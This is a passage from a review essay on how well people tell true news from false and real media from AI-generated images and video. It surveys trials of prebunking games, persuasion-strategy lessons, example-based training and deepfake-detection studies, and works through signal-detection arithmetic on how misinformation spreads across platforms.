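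The model had an easier task, though, because it searched more than two years after the articles appeared. By then, several had disappeared from the web and search engines had had time to demote others. The model also used a different search engine. So the simulation does not show that a chatbot would find equally good results on the day a false story appears.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested how well a language model judges recent claims without searching. They gave GPT-4o-mini 240 false claims written by AI and 40 true ones, all about events after its training data ended, and asked it to rate them as various American adults would. In a random pair of one true and one false claim, the model rated the true one higher about 68% of the time. People who rated claims from the same collection without training did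 so 76% of the time.

On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims only 0.28 points above false claims for which it reported no factual basis. The gap was 1.27 points for false claims on topics it had some information about. Like human readers, it did worst when it had the least information to compare a claim with. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the chatbots people use in late 2026, which can also search the web, so its score is a poor guide to their accuracy. But even a better model would lack facts about yesterday's events without a search tool, and with one it would still depend on what others have published.

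Even a fairly accurate chatbot may not improve its users' judgement. Guo and colleagues cite DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that fact-checking information from a language model can reduce people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A user who trusts the model will reject a true headline that the model wrongly labels false. People tend to follow a verdict from an apparently reliable source even when the verdict is wrong, as Horne and Nevo found with misplaced warning labels.

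Longer conversations can have a different effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The model gave people information about a belief they already held. This does not show that a chatbot can judge a post a user saw minutes ago, when the evidence needed to check it may not yet exist.

### Training that only adds doubt

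A course can reduce belief in false news without teaching anyone to recognise it. Suppose a course turned Reader A from the first section into the warier Reader B. The reader would only have become more suspicious of all headlines, and so would accept half as many false ones but also reject another 20 of every 100 true ones. If researchers tested readers only on false headlines, the course would look very effective.

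The risk of making people doubt accurate news matters most for inoculation, also called prebunking, which teaches people common manipulation techniques before they meet them. The lessons may describe emotional language, appeals to fear or attacks on an opponent's character, all of which can also appear in accurate news.

*Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) shows that training can help people detect fallacious posts without helping them tell those posts from sound ones. Participants watched one of three short videos, each about a different fallacy. All three groups were better than a control group at detecting posts that contained the fallacy in their video. Only the video about straw man arguments, which misrepresent what an opponent has said, also made people better at telling such posts from sound ones. The video about moving the goalposts, or changing the standard of proof once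 someone has met it, seemed to make people distrust both kinds of post.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) tested whether inoculation games make players better judges or only warier. They reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, using the same kind of analysis that Higham and colleagues applied to Bad News. When the true and false items were comparable, players called more items false after playing but did not get better at telling them apart.

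*The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* reports a similar pattern among 421 people who played Bad News. Their discernment score rose by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23. Their score for recognising real news fell by a statistically significant 0.17 points.

The designers of the games have since replied with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped carry out the early tests of Bad News. The team found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more doubtful overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the analysis a direct rebuttal of the earlier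 reanalysis.

But another pooled analysis of similar size, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and also uses individual answers and signal detection theory. It found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones. Paying people to be accurate was the only method that improved their judgement without making them more suspicious.

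The two analyses could not both be right if they covered the same lessons and test items, so their results probably depend heavily on which studies they included. The kind of test item may matter too. Simchon and colleagues describe inoculation as a way to help people distinguish credible from manipulative content. But people can get better at recognising manipulation without getting better at recognising falsehood, because some true claims use manipulative techniques and some false ones are calmly worded. Guo and colleagues cite one trial in which inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt.

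In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) described their unfinished reanalysis of individual answers and concluded that it was not yet clear whether lessons of this kind helped people tell true information from false or only made them more sceptical. The later analysis by Simchon and colleagues strengthens the case for inoculation, but the question remains open because there is a contrary result from almost as many participants.

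Findings also differ on how long any benefit lasts. Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023), in *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media*, found that a short media-literacy lesson improved discernment immediately and two weeks later. But *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found that neither Bad News nor lessons teaching source evaluation within school subjects produced a lasting improvement after three months. A fact-checking workshop produced only a marginal improvement on one test item.

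### Teaching common persuasion strategies

Guo and colleagues tried to teach people how misinformation persuades without making them more cynical. They used a language model to help sort the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims from 51 languages into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with appeals to fear and fabricated information.

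The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. Some participants read about the 13 groups and practised identifying them in three claims, with feedback. One version of this lesson included a reminder that persuasive wording does not by itself make a claim false. Other participants received that reminder alone, an accuracy prompt, or no instruction. Everyone then rated the believability of seven true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale.

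The table compares the full lesson, including the reminder, with no instruction:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Gap between ratings of true and false claims, all claims | +0.23 points (not significant) |
| The same gap, unfamiliar topics | +0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) |
| The same gap, familiar topics | +0.04 points (95% interval −0.43 to 0.50) |
| Belief in true claims | Virtually none |
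| Belief in false claims | −0.23 points |

The lesson did not significantly improve discernment on average, which was the planned main outcome. On a secondary measure, the chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80%, but this only just reached statistical significance, before any correction for testing several outcomes.

The lesson's gain on unfamiliar topics is plausible, because readers who know nothing about a claim can judge it only by its source and presentation. An accuracy prompt produced no detectable gain on those topics. But the interval for the lesson's gain barely excludes zero. Participants also reported their familiarity after the lesson, so the lesson could have influenced which topics they considered familiar.

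The result for true claims is more reassuring, as their average rating was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five conditions. Unlike the players of Bad News, these participants did not become more suspicious of accurate information. The reminder may have helped, although people who learned the strategies without it did not believe true claims any less either.

Some people found the lesson tedious. Only 85% of those assigned to learn the strategies finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the others, so the people who stayed may have been more motivated. AI wrote all the false claims in the experiment, and the lesson might work differently on falsehoods written by people. More than three-quarters of the claims in the collection behind the lesson were false or misleading, and fact-checkers had chosen them all, so we cannot tell from this collection how often ordinary accurate posts use the same strategies.

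### Learning from examples

Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, tried teaching people to tell true headlines from false ones without giving them any rules. They note that people can already do this fairly well but seldom use a rule they can state. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 327 Americans reported using such a rule for only 6% of their judgements. Rules about tone can also mislead, because reputable outlets often publish negative headlines. They also cite an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable outlets, in which 52% evoked negative sentiment and only 18% were neutral.

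Their training method used 64 headlines and resembles how a trainee radiologist learns to recognise tumours from many labelled scans. Participants first looked at labelled examples, with true and false headlines in separate groups, which makes it easier to notice what each kind has in common. They then classified a mixture of both, which draws attention to the differences, and learned at once whether they were right.

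Across three experiments with 1,135 participants in total, the results were encouraging but uneven:

- In the first experiment, with 214 people, the training significantly improved discernment, but a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for the effect.
- In the second, with 483 people, the researchers added badges for good performance, and the effect became smaller.
- In the third, with 438 people, they kept the game elements but put the hardest headlines first, and found a significant improvement with strong Bayesian evidence.

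Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspect that the badges discouraged people in the second experiment. The headlines became harder during the training, so participants could see their performance getting worse. The third experiment reversed this by starting with the hardest headlines. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the disappointing result, and the third experiment's success needs repeating. An earlier attempt with 42 headlines had also failed, and the large preprint on prebunking found no significant benefit from feedback.

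If the method works, one advantage over lists of warning signs is that teachers can replace the examples when false stories change, without first working out which new signs to describe. They still need examples that someone has already checked, so this kind of intuition depends on professional fact-checking or a substitute for it. Users on an ordinary feed seldom learn whether they were right, so they get little of the feedback that the training provides.

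### Whether people can reasonably protect themselves

In *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, the philosopher Boyd Millar (2021) concludes that no method most people can reasonably adopt would largely protect their beliefs from misinformation on social media. Leaving social media would work, but many people depend on it to stay in touch with friends and family.

Millar is replying to the philosophers Michel Croce and Tommaso Piazza, who, by his account, think social media users should also follow traditional outlets that respect journalistic norms. A reader who does so may come across a report that refutes a false story. If the outlets don't mention the story at all, that also suggests it is false, because they would probably have covered it if it were true. People could then detect falsehoods without investigating each post.

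Millar thinks both parts of this argument are overstated. Corrections usually improve people's beliefs only partly and for a limited time, and a false claim can still influence people who accept that it is false. A story that a reader hasn't seen in mainstream outlets may still be true, since editors may have considered it unimportant or the reader may have missed the coverage. Readers who distrust these outlets may even suspect a cover-up. Traditional outlets also repeat falsehoods when they report what politicians say, sometimes giving both sides equal space.

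Millar raises a similar objection to careful reflection. Thinking harder helps only when a false claim conflicts with something the reader already knows, and most people know little about vaccine science or election security. Even readers who reject a falsehood may find it slightly more believable the next time they see it. He grants that better habits would do some good, but thinks the improvement would probably be too small to justify the expense of teaching them.

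The trials support Millar's main conclusion. None of them found a method that came close to protecting most people. In the experiment by Elsweiler and colleagues, 31% of participants believed a misleading article after searching with a tool built for the purpose. After the full lesson tested by Guo and colleagues, people still had about a one in five chance of ranking a random pair of claims in the wrong order. In Germany, trained participants no longer did detectably better than untrained ones after two weeks.

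Millar's case against teaching is weaker. A small improvement may be worthwhile if it costs little and reaches many people, and an online exercise with 64 headlines is cheap compared with a school course. The classroom trials of lateral reading also suggest that sustained teaching can achieve more than a pop-up. Millar is right about falsehoods that people reject, but the effect may be modest, since Orchinik and colleagues measured small effects of repetition.

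None of these trials gave people a varied news diet, so they test Croce and Piazza's proposal only indirectly. In the experiment with recorded searches, people who saw only very reliable sites believed the false article about as often as people who had not searched, which counts against the hope that good information will correct a false belief. Those sites may have covered the general subject without mentioning the false claim, and readers did not seem to treat the omission as evidence against the claim.

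Other results support Croce and Piazza. People who know more about politics are better at judging political news, and regular reading is one way to acquire that knowledge. Readers who already have it when they meet a false story do not have to rely on search terms copied from the story. Reading varied sources might therefore be more useful for building background knowledge than for finding corrections, although it would still help little with a new claim on an unfamiliar subject.

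Checking individual posts takes much more time. Participants in the tip experiment averaged about seven minutes per article, including the time they spent answering questions afterwards. Geeng, Yee and Roesner watched users scroll through their feeds, and none of them searched. People can reasonably spend several minutes on a story that affects their health or their vote, but not on every post in a feed.

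## Judging AI-generated text, images and video

Synthetic media is AI-generated text, images, audio or video, whether true or false. Odd wording or badly edited pictures used to make some false posts look suspicious, but AI can now produce clean prose and convincing pictures in seconds. Users who know this may also start to doubt genuine posts. In most experiments on the subject, people judge whether an item is AI-made, not whether it is true.

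### AI-made and false are not the same

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture that showed the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which manages Britain's railway lines, halted trains until it could carry out safety inspections, and this delayed 32 services, according to Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. Anyone who recognised that picture as AI-made would have had good reason to reject what it showed. In other cases the two questions have different answers:

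| | What the post conveys is true | What the post conveys is false |
|---|---|---|
| A person or a camera made it | A photograph of today's flood with a correct caption | A ten-year-old photograph of a flood, captioned as today's |
| AI made it | A correct AI-drawn diagram of cell division | The picture of the damaged bridge |

Users can correctly judge whether AI made an image and still misjudge the post. For example, they may recognise an old flood photograph as genuine but wrongly believe it shows today's weather, or they may reject an accurate diagram because AI drew it.

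Some synthetic media makes no factual claim. In 2024, pictures of Jesus merged with a shrimp spread widely on social media. In *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, Russell (2026) calls them "AI slop", low-quality content that people produce mainly for engagement and profit. Such pictures may annoy users and crowd out better posts, but few people would mistake them for news.

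AI-made content is also now too common for its origin to be much of a warning sign. Russell cites a 2025 estimate that AI had generated 52% of all articles posted online. A reader who refused to believe any AI-generated article would avoid many errors but also reject every accurate one.

### How detection has changed with the generators

In a typical detection experiment, people see a mixture of real and AI-made items and say which is which. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. In *As good as chance*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on deepfakes (AI-generated items made to pass as real), with 86,155 participants in total. They last searched for papers in October 2024.

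| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Diel and colleagues conclude that people detect deepfakes no better than chance, because the confidence intervals for accuracy all include 50%. But the intervals are wide, and the one for audio also includes 80%. When they pooled odds ratios instead, they got a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which is worse than guessing. They included only studies of high-quality deepfakes, so the figures do not cover all AI-generated content.

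AI-generated images seem to have become harder to recognise since then. American adults identified pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI).

As with headlines, a 54% detection rate for AI-made pictures means little without the rate at which people mistake real photographs for AI. People who call 54% of AI-made pictures "AI" are guessing if they say the same of 54% of real photographs, but they can usefully tell the two apart if they say it of just 20%.

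*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for video. Each clip in its test set, also called DF26, shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The AI-made clips came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session, a volunteer labelled 30 clips as real or fake without knowing that half were fake. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, but volunteers could replay each one up to ten times.

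A third of the clips came from DF26 and the rest from two other test sets, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. In those two sets, AI mostly alters or animates a face instead of generating the whole scene. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two using the formulas in the first section, gives the approximate chance that a random fake would look more artificial to a volunteer than a random real clip.

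| Test set | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 71% |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 83% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 79% |

Volunteers called 52.6% of DF26's fake clips fake, but only 24% of its real ones, so they were not just guessing. Shykula and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. Volunteers were still clearly worse at judging the new videos than the other fakes.

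Results also varied between generators. Volunteers recognised as fake only 25% of the clips from one version of LTX 2.3, an open-source model that built each clip from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake at almost the same rate, so they apparently could not tell these clips from real footage. They recognised 75% of clips from Alibaba's Wan 2.6 and 77% from Grok Imagine 1.0, both commercial systems released within a few months of LTX 2.3. A new generator is not always harder to detect than an older one, and the method of making a clip may matter as much as its date.

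Volunteers could not hear whether the speech matched the lips, which may have made the task harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI content combining video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone. However, technical students who know they are being tested probably look more carefully than most people do on a feed.

People were already poor at recognizing AI-generated text before ChatGPT was released. In a survey between June and September 2022, most respondents in Germany, China and the United States mistook AI-made news articles, portraits and audio for human work, according to The Decoder. In a later study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for human writing 77% of the time. In another, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80%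 of cases.

Knowing the person in a picture may not help either. ChatGPT can produce pictures of well-known people that viewers cannot distinguish from photographs, according to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. The participants saw the pictures at a good size and could not view them on phones, so they had a better view than many users get on a feed.

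### Why visible flaws are a poor long-term guide

Many people learned to spot AI pictures by looking for extra fingers, strange eyes or garbled lettering. In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*, an expert says these signs have largely disappeared as the technology has improved. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on how people look at synthetic media, also found that detection gets harder as content becomes more realistic and has fewer visible anomalies.

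A rule such as "count the fingers" works only as long as flaws are much more common in AI-made pictures than in real ones. Suppose that half the pictures a person sees are AI-made, and that 5% of real photographs contain something that looks like a flaw, such as an awkwardly placed hand or marks from image compression. The person calls a picture AI-made if it has a flaw and real if it does not. The table shows what happens as generators improve:

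| AI pictures with a visible flaw | Flawed pictures that are AI-made | Flawless pictures that are AI-made | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 30% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% | 52.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but they show how an outdated rule causes errors in both directions. A lack of flaws used to be fairly good evidence that a picture was a real photograph, but now it is almost no evidence. A growing proportion of the pictures that look wrong are also real photographs, so people who still use the rule will be wrong more often when they call a picture fake.

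People may keep relying on intuition because they rarely find out when it has failed. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, suggests that people remember the fakes they caught, while the ones that fooled them often pass unnoticed. A user who spots one six-fingered hand a month may feel that intuition works well, however many other fakes they missed.

People who post fakes also choose which pictures to post. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures the researchers had picked for realism with unfiltered ones made from the same prompts. The picked pictures were harder to recognise than 84% of the unfiltered ones. Someone who wants one convincing fake can therefore discard the failures and leave fewer clues than someone who floods a platform with unfiltered pictures.

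Cindy Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, looks instead for implausible content. Russell describes a study in which Shen and her colleagues examined over 28,000 AI-made pictures from Instagram and found implausible physical features, behaviour or settings in even the most realistic-looking ones. Readers apply a similar plausibility check to headlines, and an impossible scene would remain impossible however well it was rendered. But people who want to deceive others will choose a believable scene, such as a damaged bridge just after an earthquake.

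### Experiments in which people did better

The largest of these experiments, by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues in Matthew Groh's research group at Northwestern University, drew 50,444 participants through a website open to anyone. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, the researchers used 149 real photographs and 450 pictures made with the diffusion models Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI-made pictures and 74% of the real ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 83%. The researchers had already left out 72 pictures that more than 90% of people got right, so the full set was somewhat easier than these figures suggest.

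Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), a summary of the study from the university's business school, reports that people could tell real from fake in about five out of six images. This figure probably reflects the study's finding that, with enough viewing time, people did no better than guessing on 17% of the AI-made pictures. As a group, participants recognised about five in six of those pictures more often than chance, but only about three in four individual judgements were right.

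The researchers also varied how long people could look. Participants correctly judged 72% of both real and AI-made pictures after one second, and 77% after five. Beyond that, more time helped only with AI-made pictures, where accuracy rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. Looking longer therefore improved people's judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. Still, participants had most of this ability after one second, much as people's first impressions of headlines were already fairly good in the experiment by Bago and colleagues.

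The results for one-second viewing are encouraging for the smell test, but the pictures came from generators available by mid-2024. Pavão used a newer one, Midjourney v7, and picked its most realistic images. In 233 sessions, 165 people correctly identified 52% of the AI-made pictures and 56% of the real ones, which is close to guessing. Quick answers were close to random, and participants needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better. Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, who were probably more familiar with AI than most people.

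In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that more than 12,500 players of an online game were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements. Players did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Portraits were the hardest in the Northwestern experiment, but all of its AI-made pictures were supposed to show people. A close-up of a face contains fewer clues than a group of people holding objects, and a landscape may contain even fewer.

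*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that people can also do well with images from newer models. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, drawn from real photographs and pictures made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. On average they got 85% right. People who said they had used texture, a painting-like look or their own intuition did slightly better than others. Among phone users, intuition was associated with accuracy about two percentage points higher.

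The same people might not do so well elsewhere. Two-thirds of the portraits were AI-made, so a participant who called every portrait AI-made would have scored about 67% on average. All the real photographs came from a single collection, and participants may have noticed its style. Accuracy also fell with age, by 0.6 percentage points for each year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. At those rates, a 65-year-old on a phone would score about 24 points lower than a 25-year-old on a phone.

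These studies give no single figure for how well people detect AI images. Kim and Kim and Pavão both used generators available in 2025 and portraits or simple pictures of people, yet average accuracy was 85% in one study and 54% in the other. The choice of generator and the selection of pictures could explain much of the gap. Ordinary users do not know which generator made a picture or how many failed attempts someone discarded, so they cannot tell when their judgement is reliable.

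Users' confidence may not show how well they can identify AI-generated content. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, most Americans were highly confident that they could identify AI-made images and videos, according to The Nation (2026). The poll then showed them two pairs of headshots, one of which came from Google's Nano Banana 2.0, and 80% of those aged 18 to 34 identified the AI images only half the time. Two pairs are too few to measure anyone's ability. In Kim and Kim's experiment, by contrast, more confident people were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users. But they rated their confidence after the test, when they may have had a sense of how well they had done.

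### Training people to recognise AI-made faces

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with ordinary face-recognition ability did worse than chance at telling AI-made faces from real ones, and even people with exceptional ability performed only at chance. AI-made faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but untrained people often intuitively take these qualities as signs of a real person.

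Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tried to correct that conclusion without teaching people to look for flaws. Their 45 participants judged a series of faces. They then completed six training blocks of 96 tasks each, as Yildirim (2026) describes in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. In each task, the researchers told participants whether a face was real or AI-made and asked them to rate a quality such as symmetry or memorability. The researchers never explained how these qualities differed between the two kinds of face.

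After training, all the participants were better at judging new faces. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at around 50% or lower. The best participants were almost perfect. Participants' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. A control group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian team repeated the result online with other people.

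All the AI-made faces came from StyleGAN, an older family of generators that works differently from the diffusion models behind many current products. Amy Dawel, who led the study, says in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that her team still needs to find out whether the training works on other AI-made faces. It might, if other generators also learn from many faces and produce unusually average ones. But a company could design its generator to make more distinctive faces, and this cue would stop working, as extra fingers did. The training also covers only faces, so it would not have helped anyone judge the picture of the bridge.

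It is also unclear how long the effects of such training last. The study of people with exceptional face recognition tested participants immediately after a short lesson. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* quotes a review by the psychologist Meike Ramon, who wrote that the lesson could not count as a lasting intervention without a later test. A different short programme was still effective 20 days later, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026).

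In 2024, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested training on pictures that weren't limited to faces. They asked 32 intelligence analysts working for the United States government to judge whether 40 pictures were AI-generated, attend a 30-minute lesson on common flaws, and judge another 40. The researchers randomized the order of the two sets so that they could compare performance on the same pictures with and without the lesson. Accuracy rose from 72% by an estimated 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well the analysts told AI-generated pictures from real ones, rose by 0.36, and they did not become detectably more inclined to call pictures AI-generated.

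This is better evidence of improved judgement than most training studies provide, but the lesson and the test used images from the same three generators. The gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose by 40 points on portraits, while the estimated changes for full-body pictures and posed groups were negative, though small enough to be due to chance. The researchers think analysts had been checking hands and bodies, which portraits hardly show, and learned from the lesson to check skin texture and sharpness too. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests the gain could easily vanish when a new generator renders skin more convincingly.

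### What synthetic media does to belief in false claims

People can fail to recognise an item as AI-made and still disbelieve it. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, participants on average rated true items higher than false ones that AI had written or altered. Readers could thus judge AI-written falsehoods partly by their content, even though people do barely better than chance at telling whether AI wrote a text.

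Neither experiment compared AI-written falsehoods with human-written versions of the same claims, so they do not show whether AI makes a false claim more convincing. AI removes misspellings and clumsy phrasing, so its false claims may be harder to spot for readers who rely on those signs. The cleaner writing should make less difference to readers who reject a claim because they know something that contradicts it.

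A synthetic picture can look like evidence for a claim. A post that only said the bridge in Lancaster had collapsed would have given Network Rail less reason to act. Halting the trains does not show that anyone believed the picture, though. An unnecessary inspection causes some delays, while ignoring a damaged bridge could kill people, so it can be sensible to act on a picture that is probably fake.

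Researchers would have to show people the same false claim with and without a synthetic picture to measure how much the picture adds to belief. Pfänder and Altay compared headlines with and without pictures and found more doubt about those with pictures. This is only indirect evidence, because the pictures were mostly ordinary ones attached to news stories, and people may respond differently to a fabricated photograph of the claimed event.

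A label's effect also depends on whether it describes how an image was made or warns that it may mislead. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to share misinformation with an AI-made image when the label was "potentially misleading" than when it was only "AI-generated". This makes sense, since a user who learns that AI made a picture still has to work out whether its message is wrong.

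### Doubt about real photographs and footage

As fakes improve, people can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues mention a politician who wrongly claimed that a real photograph of an opponent was made by AI. Such claims are hard to refute by looking at the picture, because nothing in a real photograph proves that it is real. In their experiment, people correctly identified some AI-generated pictures 99% of the time, but no real photograph more than 92% of the time.

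People in detection experiments reject a good deal of authentic material:

| Study | Real items called fake or AI-made |
|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, video clips in DF26 | 24% |
| Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, photographs | 26% |
| Pavão, photographs | 44% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary feed, because the participants knew that some items were fake. The Northwestern experiment shows how strongly asking people whether a picture is fake can affect their answers. Participants called 63% of the pictures fake at the start, but this bias shrank after only a few pictures.

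A general warning about AI fakes works partly like an instruction to look for them. Training studies suggest the risk, since many courses made people better at recognising AI-made faces but worse at recognising real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues cite one experiment in which training raised accuracy on AI-made faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. A person trained this way would make more errors overall than before if fewer than about one in five of the faces they saw were AI-made. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues also cite research in which a written list of signs, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement, so a warning that only lists things to look for may make people more suspicious without helping them recognise fakes.

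Doubt does not have to increase, however. After their lesson, the intelligence analysts improved mainly on real photographs, where their accuracy rose by an estimated 14 percentage points, although the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 27.7. Before the lesson, they had wrongly called about a third of the real photographs AI-made. The lesson included real photographs with blur and compression marks to teach them that a flaw does not prove a picture is AI-made, whereas most public warnings describe only what fakes look like.

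A warning on a particular post carries a different risk, because the warning may be wrong. If people trust labels on pictures as readily as Horne and Nevo's participants trusted misplaced labels on headlines, a platform that wrongly labels genuine footage as AI-made will persuade some viewers to reject it.

Shen argues in Russell's article that permanent suspicion is also inefficient. People used to save mental effort by believing what they saw, but now each user has to question every picture because of a problem that platforms could address more broadly. She compares synthetic misinformation to environmental pollution, which individuals can do little about by being careful. Her argument about who should bear this burden would hold even if people were better at detecting fakes, since checking a picture for ten or twenty seconds takes far longer than scrolling past it.

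## What individual judgement lets through across a whole platform

Users who judge posts better than chance can still be a poor filter for a platform. If most posts are true, people who wrongly doubt even a modest share of them will doubt far more true posts than false ones. False posts that some users believe can also keep spreading, even if people share them less readily than true ones.

### What a better-than-chance reader catches

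Suppose Reader A from the first section, who accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, scrolls through 1,000 posts, 50 of them false. Reader A believes 15 of the false posts and doubts 35, but also doubts 285 of the 950 true posts. Only 35 of the 320 doubted posts, about 11%, are false.

Real people judge about as well as Reader A, whose AUC is 0.77. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, asked Americans about widely shared claims on the 2020 election and COVID-19. Participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones averaged about 0.75 on a scale where, as with AUC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

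The share of doubted posts that are false depends heavily on the base rate:

| False posts per 1,000 | False posts doubted | False posts believed | True posts doubted | Doubted posts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 297 | 2% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 285 | 11% |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 240 | 37% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 70% |

The last row matches the usual headline experiment, in which half the items are false. In that row, 70% of the items Reader A doubts are false. On a feed with ten false posts in 1,000, only about 2% of the posts the same reader doubts are false.

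Bayes' rule gives the result for any other base rate. Reader A doubts 70% of false posts and 30% of true ones, so a doubt multiplies the odds that a post is false by 70/30, or about 2.3. When 5% of posts are false, those odds start at 1 to 19, and a doubt raises them to about 1 to 8.

Reader A's doubts still contain useful information. If a platform sent all 320 doubted posts to professional checkers, they would find 35 false ones, whereas 320 posts picked at random would contain about 16. If the platform hid every doubted post instead, it would remove about eight true posts for each false one, and the false share of the remaining posts would be about 2%, down from 5%.

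A platform could ask users to report only posts they are almost sure are false. If Reader A reported 1% of true posts, the signal detection formulas imply that they would report about 10% of false ones. The reports would cover nine or ten true posts and five false ones. About a third of the reports would be correct, but 45 of the 50 false posts would go unreported.

Better judgement would ease this trade-off, but to catch 35 of the 50 false posts while wrongly doubting only 35 true ones, a reader's d′ would have to rise from 1.05 to about 2.3 (an AUC of about 95%). None of the training methods in the earlier sections improved people's judgement of ordinary news by that much.

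The example also keeps Reader A's threshold fixed. Orchinik and colleagues found that people become more trusting on mostly accurate feeds, so a real user would probably doubt fewer than 285 true posts but believe more than 15 false ones.

### How a false post can spread more slowly and still grow

A user who believes a false post, or shares it for some other reason, shows it to new people who then make their own decisions. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that everyone who shares a post reaches 150 people. Of those who see it, 2% reshare a true post but only 1% reshare a false one. Each share of the true post then leads to 3 new shares, and each share of the false post leads to 1.5. The formula for later rounds of sharing is:

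new shares in round n = (people reached per share × proportion who reshare)ⁿ

| | True post | False post |
|---|---|---|
| New shares per share | 3 | 1.5 |
| New shares in round 5 | 243 | about 8 |
| New shares in round 10 | 59,049 | about 58 |
| Total views after ten rounds | about 13.3 million | about 25,600 |

These users filter well in relative terms, since the true post gets about 500 times as many views. But the false post still grows by half in every round. It stops growing only if fewer than one in 150 viewers (about 0.67%) reshare it. If the rate were 0.5%, the average false post would get four shares, including the original, and reach 600 people.

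Discernment compares how people treat true and false posts, but how far a false post spreads depends on how many people reshare it. People could become more discerning by sharing more true posts, and the false post would still spread as before.

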